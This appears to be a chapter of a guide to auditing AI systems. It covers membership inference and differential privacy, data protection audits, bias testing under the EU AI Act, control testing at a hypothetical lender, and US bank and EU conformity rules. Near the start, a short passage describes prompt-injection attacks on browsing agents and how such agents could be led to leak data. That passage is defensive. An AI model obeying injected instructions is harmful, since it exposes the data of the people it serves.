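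In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the data consists of people who defaulted on a loan, for example, confirming that the record was there reveals that the person defaulted.

Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, the hidden instructions that AIUC-1's testers try on them. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that such attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time against a version of Claude that operated a web browser, and 11.2 per cent with new defences. Later models resist better, but an attacker can keep trying, so limiting the damage is safer than relying on the model to resist. An attacker can steal data through an agent that reads strangers' emails, opens customer files and sends messages, but removing any one of these abilities closes that route.

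### Measuring what a model gives away

Suppose an auditor takes 10,000 people whose records the bank used for training and 10,000 similar people whose records it didn't use. The auditor runs a membership inference attack on all 20,000. The attack flags 200 people in the first group and 10 in the second as having been in the training data, so its true positive rate is 2 per cent and its false positive rate is 0.1 per cent.

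The attack correctly guesses whether a person was in the training data 50.95 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. But 200 of the 210 people it flagged were in the data, so the model leaks badly for those 200. An audit report should give the true positive rate at a low false positive rate as well as the average accuracy, because a developer could quote the average alone as proof of privacy.

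The members and non-members being compared also have to be alike. If all the members applied in 2024 and all the non-members in 2026, an attack could do well by recognising old applications. In careful tests on large language models, attacks have so far been fairly weak. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) found that under practical conditions even strong attacks would rank a random member above a random non-member less than 70 per cent of the time. Because this figure is an average, a few people can still be easy to identify.

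Testing can only show what known attacks achieve. Differential privacy limits all of them, including attacks nobody has invented yet. During training, the developer restricts how much any one record can change the model and adds random noise. The aim is that the finished model would be almost as likely to come out the same way if any one person's record were missing. Formally, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results of the training method M:

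Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and smaller is stricter. Now let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to say "her record was used". If her record was in D but not in D′, the left side is the attacker's true positive rate and the probability on the right is the false positive rate. So:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate

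With ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the attacker can identify at most about 0.27 per cent of members, or 27 out of 10,000. The protection weakens quickly as ε grows:

| ε | Most members an attacker can identify, at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 14.8% |
| 8 | No useful limit |

The formula also lets an auditor check a developer's claim. In the bank's test, the true positive rate was 20 times the false positive rate, which would require an ε of at least 3. Even after a generous allowance for chance, the required ε stays above 2. If the developer had promised ε = 1, the claim was wrong, perhaps because of a programming error.

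Most practical methods give a slightly weaker guarantee, which adds a small allowance, δ (delta), to the right-hand side. δ needs to be tiny because, with a million records and a δ of 0.001, a method that published about 1,000 people's records at random would satisfy the definition.

Differential privacy usually limits what a model can reveal about one record, so if a bank holds five records on someone at ε = 1 each, the limit for that person is ε = 5. Each new model trained on the same records adds to the privacy loss. The guarantee doesn't cover prompts, retrieved documents or logs, and it doesn't stop a model from learning facts about groups. If the model learns that most workers at a failing factory miss their payments, it can reveal something about a worker whose record was not in the training data.

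Adding noise to protect privacy also makes a model less accurate. Google's VaultGemma, a small language model released in September 2025, has a privacy guarantee with an ε of at most 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Google said it was about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. The noise tends to hide rare patterns most, so an auditor should check whether the bank's privacy measures have made its model worse for small groups.

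### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cyber AI Profile adds AI to an existing security programme. It follows NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which many organisations already use. The framework lists 106 desired outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For each outcome, Megas and colleagues add notes on AI under three headings. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI for defence, and "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI. They also give each outcome a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational), but acknowledge that the ratings are subjective.

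If the bank already reviews staff access every quarter, it could give each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, then include the agents in the same review, so it would not need a separate programme for them. Its backup tests would also cover restoring a validated model and clean training data after a poisoning attack. Encrypting data as it moves between systems gets the lowest priority under all three headings, because AI changes little about how to do it.

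The profile is still a preliminary draft. NIST published it on 16 December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026, and held three online working sessions on it in April and May. The project page, which now calls it the "Cyber SI Profile", lists the comments as under review. An auditor who uses the draft should cite its date and not treat it as a requirement. The profile will be voluntary, although KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026) suggests that regulators may come to use it as a benchmark.

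It also leaves out everything beyond cybersecurity. A bank could protect every record perfectly and still have had no right to collect them.

### Turning data protection law into audit questions

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom. Between August 2023 and May 2024 it audited companies that make or supply AI recruitment tools, with their consent. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports 296 recommendations, of which the companies accepted 97 per cent in full and 3 per cent in part. *Recruiting the right AI*, by the law firm Doyle Clayton, says the largest number concerned how companies manage privacy, closely followed by impact assessments.

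The findings show how an auditor can turn each legal principle into something to check.

Auditors should check whether the company collected the data for the purpose it now uses it for. Most of the suppliers had reused candidates' details to train, test or maintain their tools, and many could not show that this was compatible with the original purpose. An auditor should compare what candidates read when they applied with the list of data sets used in training.

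The law requires a recognised ground, such as consent, for each use of personal data, and an additional condition for "special category" data such as ethnicity or health. The "controller", who decides how and why to use the data, must identify the ground and any additional condition. Some suppliers wrongly called themselves "processors", a term for those who only follow a customer's instructions. A supplier that uses data from every customer's candidates to build one central model is a controller for that work, regardless of its contract.

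Auditors checking for data minimisation look at whether the tool could work with less data. One supplier had examined each data field and decided to collect no more than ten years of job history. Others stored photographs that they didn't obviously need.

One company promised in its privacy notice to delete profiles after a year, but it restarted the year whenever a profile changed, so it kept most of them indefinitely. An auditor can find this problem by sorting the database by date of first collection and looking at the oldest records, but not by reading the notice.

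**Impact assessment.** A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) describes a planned use of personal data and sets out whether it is necessary, the risks to people and the measures that reduce them. The law usually requires one for AI recruitment tools. Some companies wrote theirs only after they had started using the data, or just before an audit. One supplier of assessment games hadn't reviewed its DPIAs since 2019, despite several significant changes to its tool. An auditor should compare the date on the DPIA with the first entry in the system's logs. In the EU, companies can reuse parts of a DPIA in the AI Act's separate assessment of fundamental rights, as DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

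Some companies also logged every time someone viewed, edited or deleted a record but never reviewed the logs properly. Controls like this, which work as designed but protect nobody, are common.

The ICO's audits relied on policies, interviews and technical documents, and excluded generative AI. Those methods are good at finding misuse of data, but they would not show whether a model had memorised someone's CV. The companies had also agreed to be audited, so suppliers in general may well handle data worse.

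### Deleting data that has already shaped a model

If an applicant asks the bank to delete her data, the bank can remove her from its database and training set in minutes, but this does not change the model already trained on her record. According to the ICO's general guidance on AI, deleting training data does not necessarily mean deleting the models built from it, unless a model contains the data or someone could infer the data from it. Whether the bank must also delete the model therefore depends partly on the kind of leakage test described above.

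Retraining a model without a person's record is the most reliable way to remove the record's influence, but it can be very expensive for a large model. Some developers train a model in separate parts, so that they only have to retrain the part that used the record. "Machine unlearning" methods try to adjust a trained model so that it behaves as if the record had never been in its training data. It is hard to verify that they worked, because an attack that finds no trace of the record may have been too weak to detect it. Regulators sometimes require a company to delete the whole model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, delete face recognition models it had built from users' photographs.

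A bank might reasonably retrain its model every quarter and leave out the data of applicants who have asked for deletion since the last retraining. An auditor should then check the backups. If the bank restores last year's training data after an attack, the deleted applicants' records will be restored too unless someone applies the deletion list again.

### California's risk assessments and cybersecurity audits

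California's new privacy regulations took effect on 1 January 2026. They require a risk assessment for any new or existing use of personal data that poses a "significant risk" to privacy, according to Loeb & Loeb's *California Privacy Regulations Requiring Cybersecurity Audits and Risk Assessments* (2025). By 1 April 2028, companies must send the regulator a summary of the assessments and a statement that they completed them.

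Some companies also need a yearly cybersecurity audit. Wyrick Robbins' *California's New CCPA Cybersecurity Audit Regulations* gives the thresholds. A company qualifies if it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. It also qualifies if its revenue exceeds $26.625 million and in the previous year it handled the data of at least 250,000 consumers or households, or the sensitive data of at least 50,000 consumers.

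The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) sets the first deadlines by revenue:

| Annual revenue | First certification due |
|---|---|
| Over $100 million | 1 April 2028 |
| $50 million to $100 million | 1 April 2029 |
| Under $50 million | 1 April 2030 |

Data Protection Report's *Getting ready for California's new cybersecurity audit requirements* (2026) explains that the largest companies' first audits will cover the year from 1 January 2027. There is therefore no evidence yet of what these audits find.

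The auditor may be an employee, but must report to a manager without direct responsibility for the cybersecurity programme (Faegre Drinker, 2025). This is weaker than reporting to the board, since that manager may still want a clean result. The audit covers up to 18 components, mostly ordinary security measures such as authentication, encryption and access controls, and the auditor decides which ones apply. A recruitment company could pass on all of them even if its model revealed candidates' phone numbers, unless the auditor treated the model as a place where personal information is stored.

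### Collecting sensitive data to test for bias

Data protection law pushes companies to collect as little personal data as possible, but an auditor needs data on people's race to calculate impact ratios by race. *It's complicated* (2025) describes this as a tension between removing bias from algorithms and data protection law.

Several of the recruitment companies that the ICO audited tried to avoid the problem by guessing candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names. The ICO objected that the guesses still count as special category data, that candidates often didn't know about them, and that they aren't accurate enough to monitor bias.

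Wrong guesses about which group people belong to tend to hide bias. Suppose a tool selects 50 per cent of one group and 38 per cent of another group of the same size, an impact ratio of 0.76. If the company misclassifies 20 per cent of each group as belonging to the other, the measured rates become 47.6 and 40.4 per cent and the ratio rises to 0.85, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it.

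The ICO suggests an optional survey after the recruitment process. Such a survey is more accurate and more honest, but people can decline to answer, which creates the same missing-data problem as in the New York audits.

The EU has written a specific exception. The EU AI Act's *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*, or Article 4a, lets companies use sensitive data to find and correct bias where this is "strictly necessary". It applies to makers of high-risk systems and, for biases that could cause serious harm or unlawful discrimination, to makers and users of other AI systems too. A company must meet all six conditions:

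- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the company applies strong security such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents it.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
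- Its records explain why using the data was strictly necessary.

The European Commission had proposed a looser test of simple necessity. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the strict test, the National Law Review reported, and lawmakers restored it, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the exception by calling bias detection a substantial public interest. It gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits, where bias could shut some groups out of public services.

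*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the conditions into questions that an auditor could use almost unchanged. Do the logs record every access to the sensitive data? Can the company prove that it deleted the data? Why wouldn't synthetic data have given equivalent results?

Two of the conditions make auditing harder. If the company deletes the data after correcting a bias, a later auditor can't repeat the calculation, and the company needs fresh data to check whether the bias has returned. If no other party may access the data, an outside auditor may be unable to examine it. An auditor working under the company's control could arguably count as an authorised person rather than another party, but the wording is unclear. A cautious auditor would write the test, watch the company's staff run it on the company's machines, and take away only the totals. Even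 totals can reveal an individual's result. If a table shows one Native American applicant and no selections, anyone who knows who she is can tell that she wasn't selected.

### The auditor's own copies

When an auditor copies a client's data, attackers have another place to steal it from. An audit firm with 30 clients might hold 30 sets of applicants' records on systems that none of those clients control. A copied model is as sensitive as the data it was trained on. The audit can also create new risks, because a successful extraction test leaves real people's details in the auditor's files, along with a working method for extracting more.

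Auditors often have good reason to keep evidence, since someone may challenge their conclusions years later, but they can usually do so without keeping the personal data. An auditor could save the test code, the totals, the model version and a cryptographic hash of the data set, which is a short string that would change if anyone altered even one record. If the company still has the data, a later reviewer can use the hash to confirm that it is the same set and then rerun the test.

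The contract should specify where the auditor will keep any copies of the data, who may open them and when they will be deleted. It should also cover the auditor's use of AI tools. An auditor who pastes 500 applications into a chatbot to summarise them has sent the bank's data to another company, and the audit may be meant to detect that kind of disclosure.

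## From audit criteria to working controls

A test for bias, drift or leaks can find a fault present on the day of the test. To stop the fault from coming back, an organisation needs controls, and an auditor has to check whether they work. The example of a hypothetical lender illustrates this process from start to finish.

The lender uses a statistical model to score 36,000 loan applications a year. The model recommends refusing 12,000 of them, and a member of staff reviews each one before the lender sends a refusal letter. The main worry is wrong data, for example a credit file that mixes up two people with the same name. The board has set two audit criteria. Reviewers should catch at least 75 per cent of refusals caused by wrong data, and no more than 2 per cent of refusal letters should go out without a review.

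### The inventory and the risk rating

The auditor starts with the lender's inventory of AI systems. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), a US bank regulator, published a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises what a bank might record about each system: what it is for and not for, who may use it, which data it may access, what actions it can take, and when a person should review or suspend it.

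The lender's entry for the scoring model covers all this. But when the auditor compares the inventory with a year of supplier invoices, she finds a tool that checks applicants' incomes and feeds the result into the score. Nobody had listed it, because the team that bought it thought of it as a data service.

The next step is to rate the model's risk. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance distinguishes between a model's inherent risk, which comes from factors such as its complexity, assumptions and data, and its materiality, which reflects what the bank uses it for and how much depends on the output. The lender's model is fairly simple, but it affects every loan, so it gets a high rating. The OCC takes a similar view of AI agents, noting that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

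The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, such as losses and bad business decisions. Wrongly refusing an applicant costs the lender little, perhaps some lost interest, so a lender that follows this definition closely could underrate the harm its model does to other people. The lender therefore needs to record that harm separately.

### The risk register

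A risk register lists what could go wrong, what the organisation does about it, and who is responsible. Part of the lender's register looks like this:

| Cause | Consequence | Likelihood | Severity | Control | Owner | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A credit file mixes up two people | The lender refuses a creditworthy applicant | About 600 a year | Serious for the applicant, minor for the lender | Staff review every refusal | Head of underwriting | About 120 a year |
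| Borrowers' finances worsen | More borrowers default than the model predicts | 20% a year | $2 million to $4 million | Monthly check of defaults against predictions | Head of credit risk | 20% chance of losing $1 million to $2 million |
| A vendor changes the income-checking tool | Scores are wrong until someone notices | 10% a year | Up to 3,000 applications a month | Fixed test cases every night | Head of IT | 10% chance of about 100 wrong scores |

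Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are working. In the top row, the lender assumes that its reviewers catch 80 per cent of the 600 mistakes, which leaves 120.

That assumption needs checking, because a control can fail for the same reason as the system it is meant to correct. If reviewers look only at the credit file that led the model to a wrong answer, they will probably reach the same one. The Federal Reserve's guidance on a related problem, models that share data or assumptions, recommends assessing their risk together as well as individually.

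### Why multiplied scores mislead

Many registers use scores from 1 to 5 for likelihood and severity instead of these estimates, and rank risks by the product of the two scores. For example, a likelihood of 2 might mean a 1 to 10 per cent chance in a year, and 5 might mean more than 70 per cent. A severity of 2 might mean a loss of $10,000 to $100,000, and 4 might mean $1 million to $10 million.

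| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in routine letters | 90% (5) | $50,000 (2) | 10 | $45,000 |
| A successful discrimination claim | 5% (2) | $5 million (4) | 8 | $250,000 |

The letters rank higher, although the expected loss from the discrimination claim is more than five times as large. The scores are ordinal, meaning that they only give an order. Here a severity of 4 is about a hundred times worse than a 2, but multiplying treats it as twice as bad. If the lender had labelled its five severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the ranking would reverse with no new information about either risk, because the letters would still score 10 but the claim would score 16.

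The scores also hide differences within a level. A 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of losing $10 million both score 8, though the expected losses are $10,000 and $1 million.

It is better to write down the estimates, with ranges where people are unsure, and rank the risks by expected loss. Expected loss shouldn't be the only measure, though. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $250 million has the same expected loss as the discrimination claim, but it could bankrupt the lender, so the board should also see the chance of a loss too large to survive. The lender can rank harms to applicants separately, by how many people they affect and how badly.

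Such estimates are guesswork at first, as are the scores, but the lender can check "600 a year" against what happens. It can't do that with a likelihood of "3" that has no definition. Scores are still fine for a quick first sort, as long as nobody does arithmetic with them.

### Would the control work if staff followed it?

Auditors test a control's design to determine whether it would work if everyone followed it, and test its operation to determine whether people did follow it. SOC 2's Type 1 and Type 2 reports differ in a similar way.

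The auditor tests the design by following one application from arrival to refusal letter. She notices that the reviewer's screen shows the score and the credit file but not the applicant's payslips or proof of identity. A reviewer could follow the written procedure perfectly and still be unable to spot a credit file that belongs to someone else.

To measure how much this matters, she prepares 50 realistic applications with mixed-up credit files, puts them in the review queue without telling the reviewers which they are, and has the lender send no letters about them. The reviewers follow the procedure every time but catch only 10 of the 50. At that rate they would miss about 480 of the year's 600 mistakes, four times the number in the register.

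The auditor should also ask whether reviewers have the time and authority to disagree with the model. Reviewing 1,000 refusals a month at 15 minutes each takes 250 hours, too many for one full-time reviewer. If overturning a refusal requires a manager's signature and upholding it doesn't, tired reviewers will tend to uphold refusals. The Federal Reserve uses the term "effective challenge" for criticism of models by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get something changed. It is referring to model experts, but the same conditions apply quite well to staff who review a model's decisions.

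### Did staff follow it?

To test whether the control works in practice, the auditor picks 60 of the year's 12,000 refusal letters at random and looks for the review behind each. Three letters, or 5 per cent of the sample, went out without a review. The true rate across all the year's letters could plausibly be as high as 12 per cent.

She chose her sample from the list of letters sent rather than from the reviewers' log. The log contains only reviewed refusals, so a sample from it would have shown no failures however many letters had skipped the review.

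All three letters had gone out at the end of a month, when the queue was longest. The lender's software automatically released any refusal that had waited 48 hours, a setting missing from the written procedure.

### Rating the findings

The auditor now has two findings, and has to decide how serious each is. She can estimate how many people each one harms:

- Reviewers can't see the documents they need. If they caught 80 per cent of the mistakes, as the register assumes, they would save about 360 more people a year from a wrongful refusal.
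- About 600 letters a year go out without a review. If 5 per cent of those refusals are mistaken, that is 30 people, and a review that worked properly would save 24 of them.

She rates the missing documents as high severity and the missing reviews as medium. An auditor who checked only for signatures would have found only the missing reviews. Even with the same numbers, she would raise the rating for the missing reviews if the law required a review of every refusal, if most of the skipped reviews involved one group of applicants, or if managers had known about the release setting and kept quiet. Both findings exceed the board's limits, so the lender has to act on both, but the ratings determine how quickly it must act and who must be told.

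The lender's managers design the fixes so that the auditor stays independent. They add the payslips and proof of identity to the reviewer's screen and switch off the automatic release. They also set a five-day target for reviews, since applicants could otherwise wait weeks.

### How much a clean sample proves

The auditor returns three months after the repairs, so that her sample includes the kind of busy days when the control failed before. The reviewers catch 41 of 50 new planted applications, or 82 per cent. She then picks 60 of the new refusal letters at random and finds that a proper review preceded each one.

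This is less reassuring than it looks. If a share *p* of letters skip the review, the chance that 60 random letters include none of them is (1 − *p*)^60. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample, she sets this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

So, at 95 per cent confidence, 60 letters with no failures support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 4.9 per cent. At 1,000 refusals a month, nearly 50 letters could still be skipping the review. The board's limit is 2 per cent, so the auditor needs a larger sample:

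| Letters checked, with no failures | Failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 25 | Below 11.3% |
| 60 | Below 4.9% |
| 149 | Below 2.0% |
| 299 | Below 1.0% |

She extends the sample to 149 and finds no failures, so the lender passes. If she had found one failure among the first 60 letters, those letters would have supported only a claim that the failure rate was below about 7.7 per cent.

The arithmetic assumes random sampling, in which every letter has the same chance of selection. It doesn't hold if the lender picks the files, or if the auditor takes all 60 letters from a single day. The calculation also assumes that she recognises every failure in the sample. If she would overlook one failure in five, a clean sample of 60 supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 6.1 per cent. The result applies only to the three months she sampled.

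### Accepting the risk or withdrawing the model

After the repairs, the lender would still wrongly refuse about 108 people a year. Because the auditor planted only 50 applications, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 60 to 190. Somebody has to decide whether the lender can accept that many wrongful refusals.

It makes more sense for a senior executive to decide whether to accept a risk, within limits set by the board, than for the head of underwriting, who runs the control and has targets to meet. The board should decide on anything outside those limits. The auditor shouldn't decide, because they would then have a stake in the decision, and neither should the developers, who want to keep their model. The decision should be in writing, with reasons and an expiry date. No one at the lender can accept a breach of the law. Applicants bear the risk but have no say in the decision,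 which is a good reason to give them an easy way to appeal.

People disagree about who is responsible for a model supplied by a vendor. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) surveyed 628 financial firms, AI vendors and regulators. Among regulators, 38 per cent put primary responsibility on the regulated financial institution, compared with 18 per cent of financial firms and 16 per cent of vendors. Firms and vendors most often wanted to decide responsibility case by case. A lender should agree on this in its contract with the vendor, before anything goes wrong.

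The lender should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw the model, because delay will be easy to justify after a failure. It might run the planted-application test every month and stop using the model for refusals if reviewers catch fewer than 60 per cent. Other triggers could be defaults far above the predicted rate, an unexplained change in the income-checking tool, or too few reviewers to clear the queue. Withdrawal can be partial. The model could keep approving loans while staff decide all the other applications, provided the lender has kept enough people who know how to do so.

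### The bank guidance behind these methods

Banks have done this kind of work the longest. The OCC issued guidance for examining credit-scoring models in 1997. In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued broader guidance on model risk, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017.

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the 1997 guidance on credit scoring. A lender's policy that still cites SR 11-7 is out of date, and an auditor might question whether the lender has missed other changes.

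The main practices remain in place. Validators normally examine a model before its first use. They assess whether its design makes sense, compare its predictions with actual outcomes, and check that someone is monitoring it. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it should tell users about the limitations and consider restricting the model's use. The guidance describes a model inventory as common industry practice and says it should be detailed enough to show the models' individual and combined risks.

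Other parts of SR 26-2 are looser. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so a small lender would usually fall outside it. Under the new text, the quality of validation also depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on where the validators sit in the organisation. The consultancy Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* describes the approach as more explicitly risk-based and non-prescriptive. This flexibility is probably sensible for small banks that can't afford a separate validation department. But rigour is harder to audit than an organisation chart, which takes minutes to check, because the auditor needs evidence such as a record of models that the validators rejected or changed.

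The guidance isn't enforceable, but supervisors can act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The Federal Reserve attributes the revision to 15 years of experience and industry feedback, but its letter includes no figures on how often validation has caught a faulty model.

SR 26-2 leaves controls on generative AI and AI agents to each bank's risk management, because the technology is "novel and rapidly evolving". In April the agencies said they would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI. The OCC's November framework fills part of the gap with 16 components, from permitted uses to internal audit, and applies mostly to generative AI and agents. According to Morrison Foerster, it creates no new expectations or enforceable requirements for banks. If the invented lender were a national bank and replaced its human reviewers with an AI agent, the scoring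 model would fall under the guidance in SR 26-2 and the agent under the OCC's framework, both of which are voluntary.

State regulators supervise about 79 per cent of US banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that their umbrella group published its own questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners in September.

### Trials of a third-party process

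The assurance process that Kim and colleagues tried on a document-tagging tool and a housing tool is meant to work in any industry. The reviewer first identifies who fills each of six roles, from leaders and developers to the people the system affects. A matrix shows how responsible each role is at each stage of the system's life, and the reviewer uses it to decide what to ask each person. The reviewer also collects data, code and documents.

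She then grades each part of the work as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading, with separate grades for the team's process and the outcome. At the invented lender, the review of refusals might earn a decent grade for process, because staff followed a written procedure, but a poor one for outcome, because they caught 10 mistakes out of 50. The final report gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest means the reviewer didn't get enough access to judge, so an organisation can't improve its grade by withholding evidence.

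The researchers interviewed four people about the tagging tool and seven about the housing tool. The company had little evidence that the tagging tool was feasible, and built it partly because its leaders were eager to show they were doing something with AI. The tool's designer described "building something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing tool wanted concrete information about the model's effects on people but had no way to get it. Three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, and some knowledge was lost when people left.

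These problems are real, and a test of the model alone would have missed them. But the researchers collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system, so they never tested the half of the process that grades outcomes. They also wrote the grading scheme partly from what they learned on the tagging tool, which makes that trial weak evidence that the scheme works. They interviewed nobody from the communities the systems affected.

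The six outside experts based their favourable views on a ten-minute presentation. One found the process too high-level, and three thought reviewers might make mistakes, for reasons such as differences in judgement. Companies also may not want third-party assurance. One expert, a lawyer at a car company, could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked for submitting to it. Kim and colleagues suggest starting early, when a review costs less and people still remember why they made their decisions. The tagging tool would have been a good candidate for an early review, since users disliked it in testing and the company never put it into use.

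### How many organisations do this?

Nobody seems to have a good figure for how many organisations keep a complete AI inventory, let alone test their controls. The best evidence on inventories comes from audits of US government agencies, which have to keep them. GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) found 126 active uses of AI at the US tax agency in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. GAO recommended quality checks on the entries and clearer instructions so that staff report every use. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory only in March 2026, although the requirements date back to 2020. According to GAO, the agency's officials couldn't work out why it hadn't published one earlier, because documents were missing and staff had left.

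Hospitals have better figures on testing. In 2024, 71 per cent of US hospitals used predictive AI linked to their patient records, according to ASTP, the federal office for health technology policy. Of the hospitals using it, 82 per cent said they had evaluated it for accuracy and 74 per cent for bias, while 79 per cent said they had evaluated or monitored it after launch, Healthcare Dive reported. An academic study of 2023 data, covered by MedTech Dive, put the share evaluating their models at 61 per cent and called for more hospitals to test models on their own data.

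The hospitals were describing their own practices, and "evaluated" could mean anything from reading a vendor's brochure to planting errors and counting how many the staff caught. With a definition that loose, the hypothetical lender could also have reported in a survey that it reviewed its model's refusals.

In finance, the Cambridge survey found that 54 per cent of firms were at least piloting AI for credit-risk modelling, and 55 per cent named the loss of human oversight among the main risks. An older survey of 118 British firms, by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that nearly half of those using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it (Finextra, *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*). *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026) said that a new British survey would close on 31 July 2026.

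## What the law requires to be audited

An organisation can often skip every test described so far without breaking the law. Where the law does require checks, who has to do them matters a great deal.

Some laws require an independent audit. The EU's Digital Services Act requires one every year for the largest online platforms, and New York City's Local Law 144 requires one for hiring tools. Other laws allow self-assessment. Under the EU's AI Act, a bank that builds its own loan-scoring system will do its own check and sign a declaration that the system complies. A few laws give legal protection to companies that follow a voluntary framework. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk.

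The Texas defence could be hard to apply because organisations can choose which of the profile's suggested actions to take. A company and the state's attorney general could easily disagree about how many actions amount to substantial compliance.

### Which systems the EU treats as high-risk

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on the "provider" of a high-risk system, the organisation that develops the system, or has someone develop it, and then sells it or uses it under its own name. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or because of what it is for. Annex I lists the product laws. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

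Suppose the bank with the loan-screening assistant starts lending in Germany. The assistant is high-risk because it judges whether people are creditworthy, and the bank's tool for screening job applicants is high-risk too. But as Lewis Silkin points out, not every AI system in a listed sector is high-risk. For example, a chatbot that tells customers when the branch opens would not be high-risk.

A provider can also claim an exemption for a system with a listed use if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only sorts loan applications by date. Systems that profile people never qualify. The provider makes this decision itself, much as employers in New York decide whether the hiring law covers them. Unlike those employers, it must write down its reasons before launch and enter the system in an EU database. A company that decides its system falls outside the listed uses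 leaves no such record, so the EU will probably also have some null compliance, where outsiders can't tell whether a company is exempt or breaking the law.

### What the provider has to do

Most of the duties correspond to things that auditors already check:

| Duty | What the bank must do | What an auditor would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, and test it against thresholds set in advance | Whether a threshold of, say, 5 per cent wrongful rejections is strict enough |
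| Data governance | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, record its origin and look for bias | How representative is "sufficiently" |
| Technical file | Describe the design, tests and limitations before launch, and keep the file up to date | Whether the file matches the version in use |
| Logging | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Whether someone could reconstruct a decision from the logs |
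| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Whether reviewers catch its mistakes |

The bank must also meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and give clear instructions to anyone else who uses the system. Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for maintaining compliance. Such systems are closer to something an auditor would examine than to an audit, although Gaebler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they "appear to be a kind of audit".

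The Act gives no numbers for most of this, so the bank has to choose "appropriate" thresholds and faces the same unanswered question as Upstart and its auditor.

### When the provider may assess itself

The assistant needs a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements, before the bank can use it. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, all except biometrics, providers follow an "internal control" procedure. According to the text of Article 43 on Springlex, this procedure "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". A notified body is an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out these assessments. Many accounts therefore wrongly say that every high-risk system needs an outside assessment.

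Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the steps. The bank verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then compares the technical file with each of the Act's requirements. Finally, it confirms that its design process and monitoring plan for the assistant match the file.

This procedure allows the people who built the assistant to do all three steps themselves. A careful bank would give the job to its internal auditors, or at least have them check the result. Nobody outside the bank has to look at the file before launch, though the authorities can demand it later and fine the bank if the system doesn't comply.

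Outside assessment applies to a narrower group of systems:

| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Loan scoring, hiring, exam marking and other listed uses outside biometrics | The provider |
| Biometric system whose provider has applied standards covering all the requirements | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
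| AI in a product covered by a law in section A of Annex I | Whoever that product law requires |

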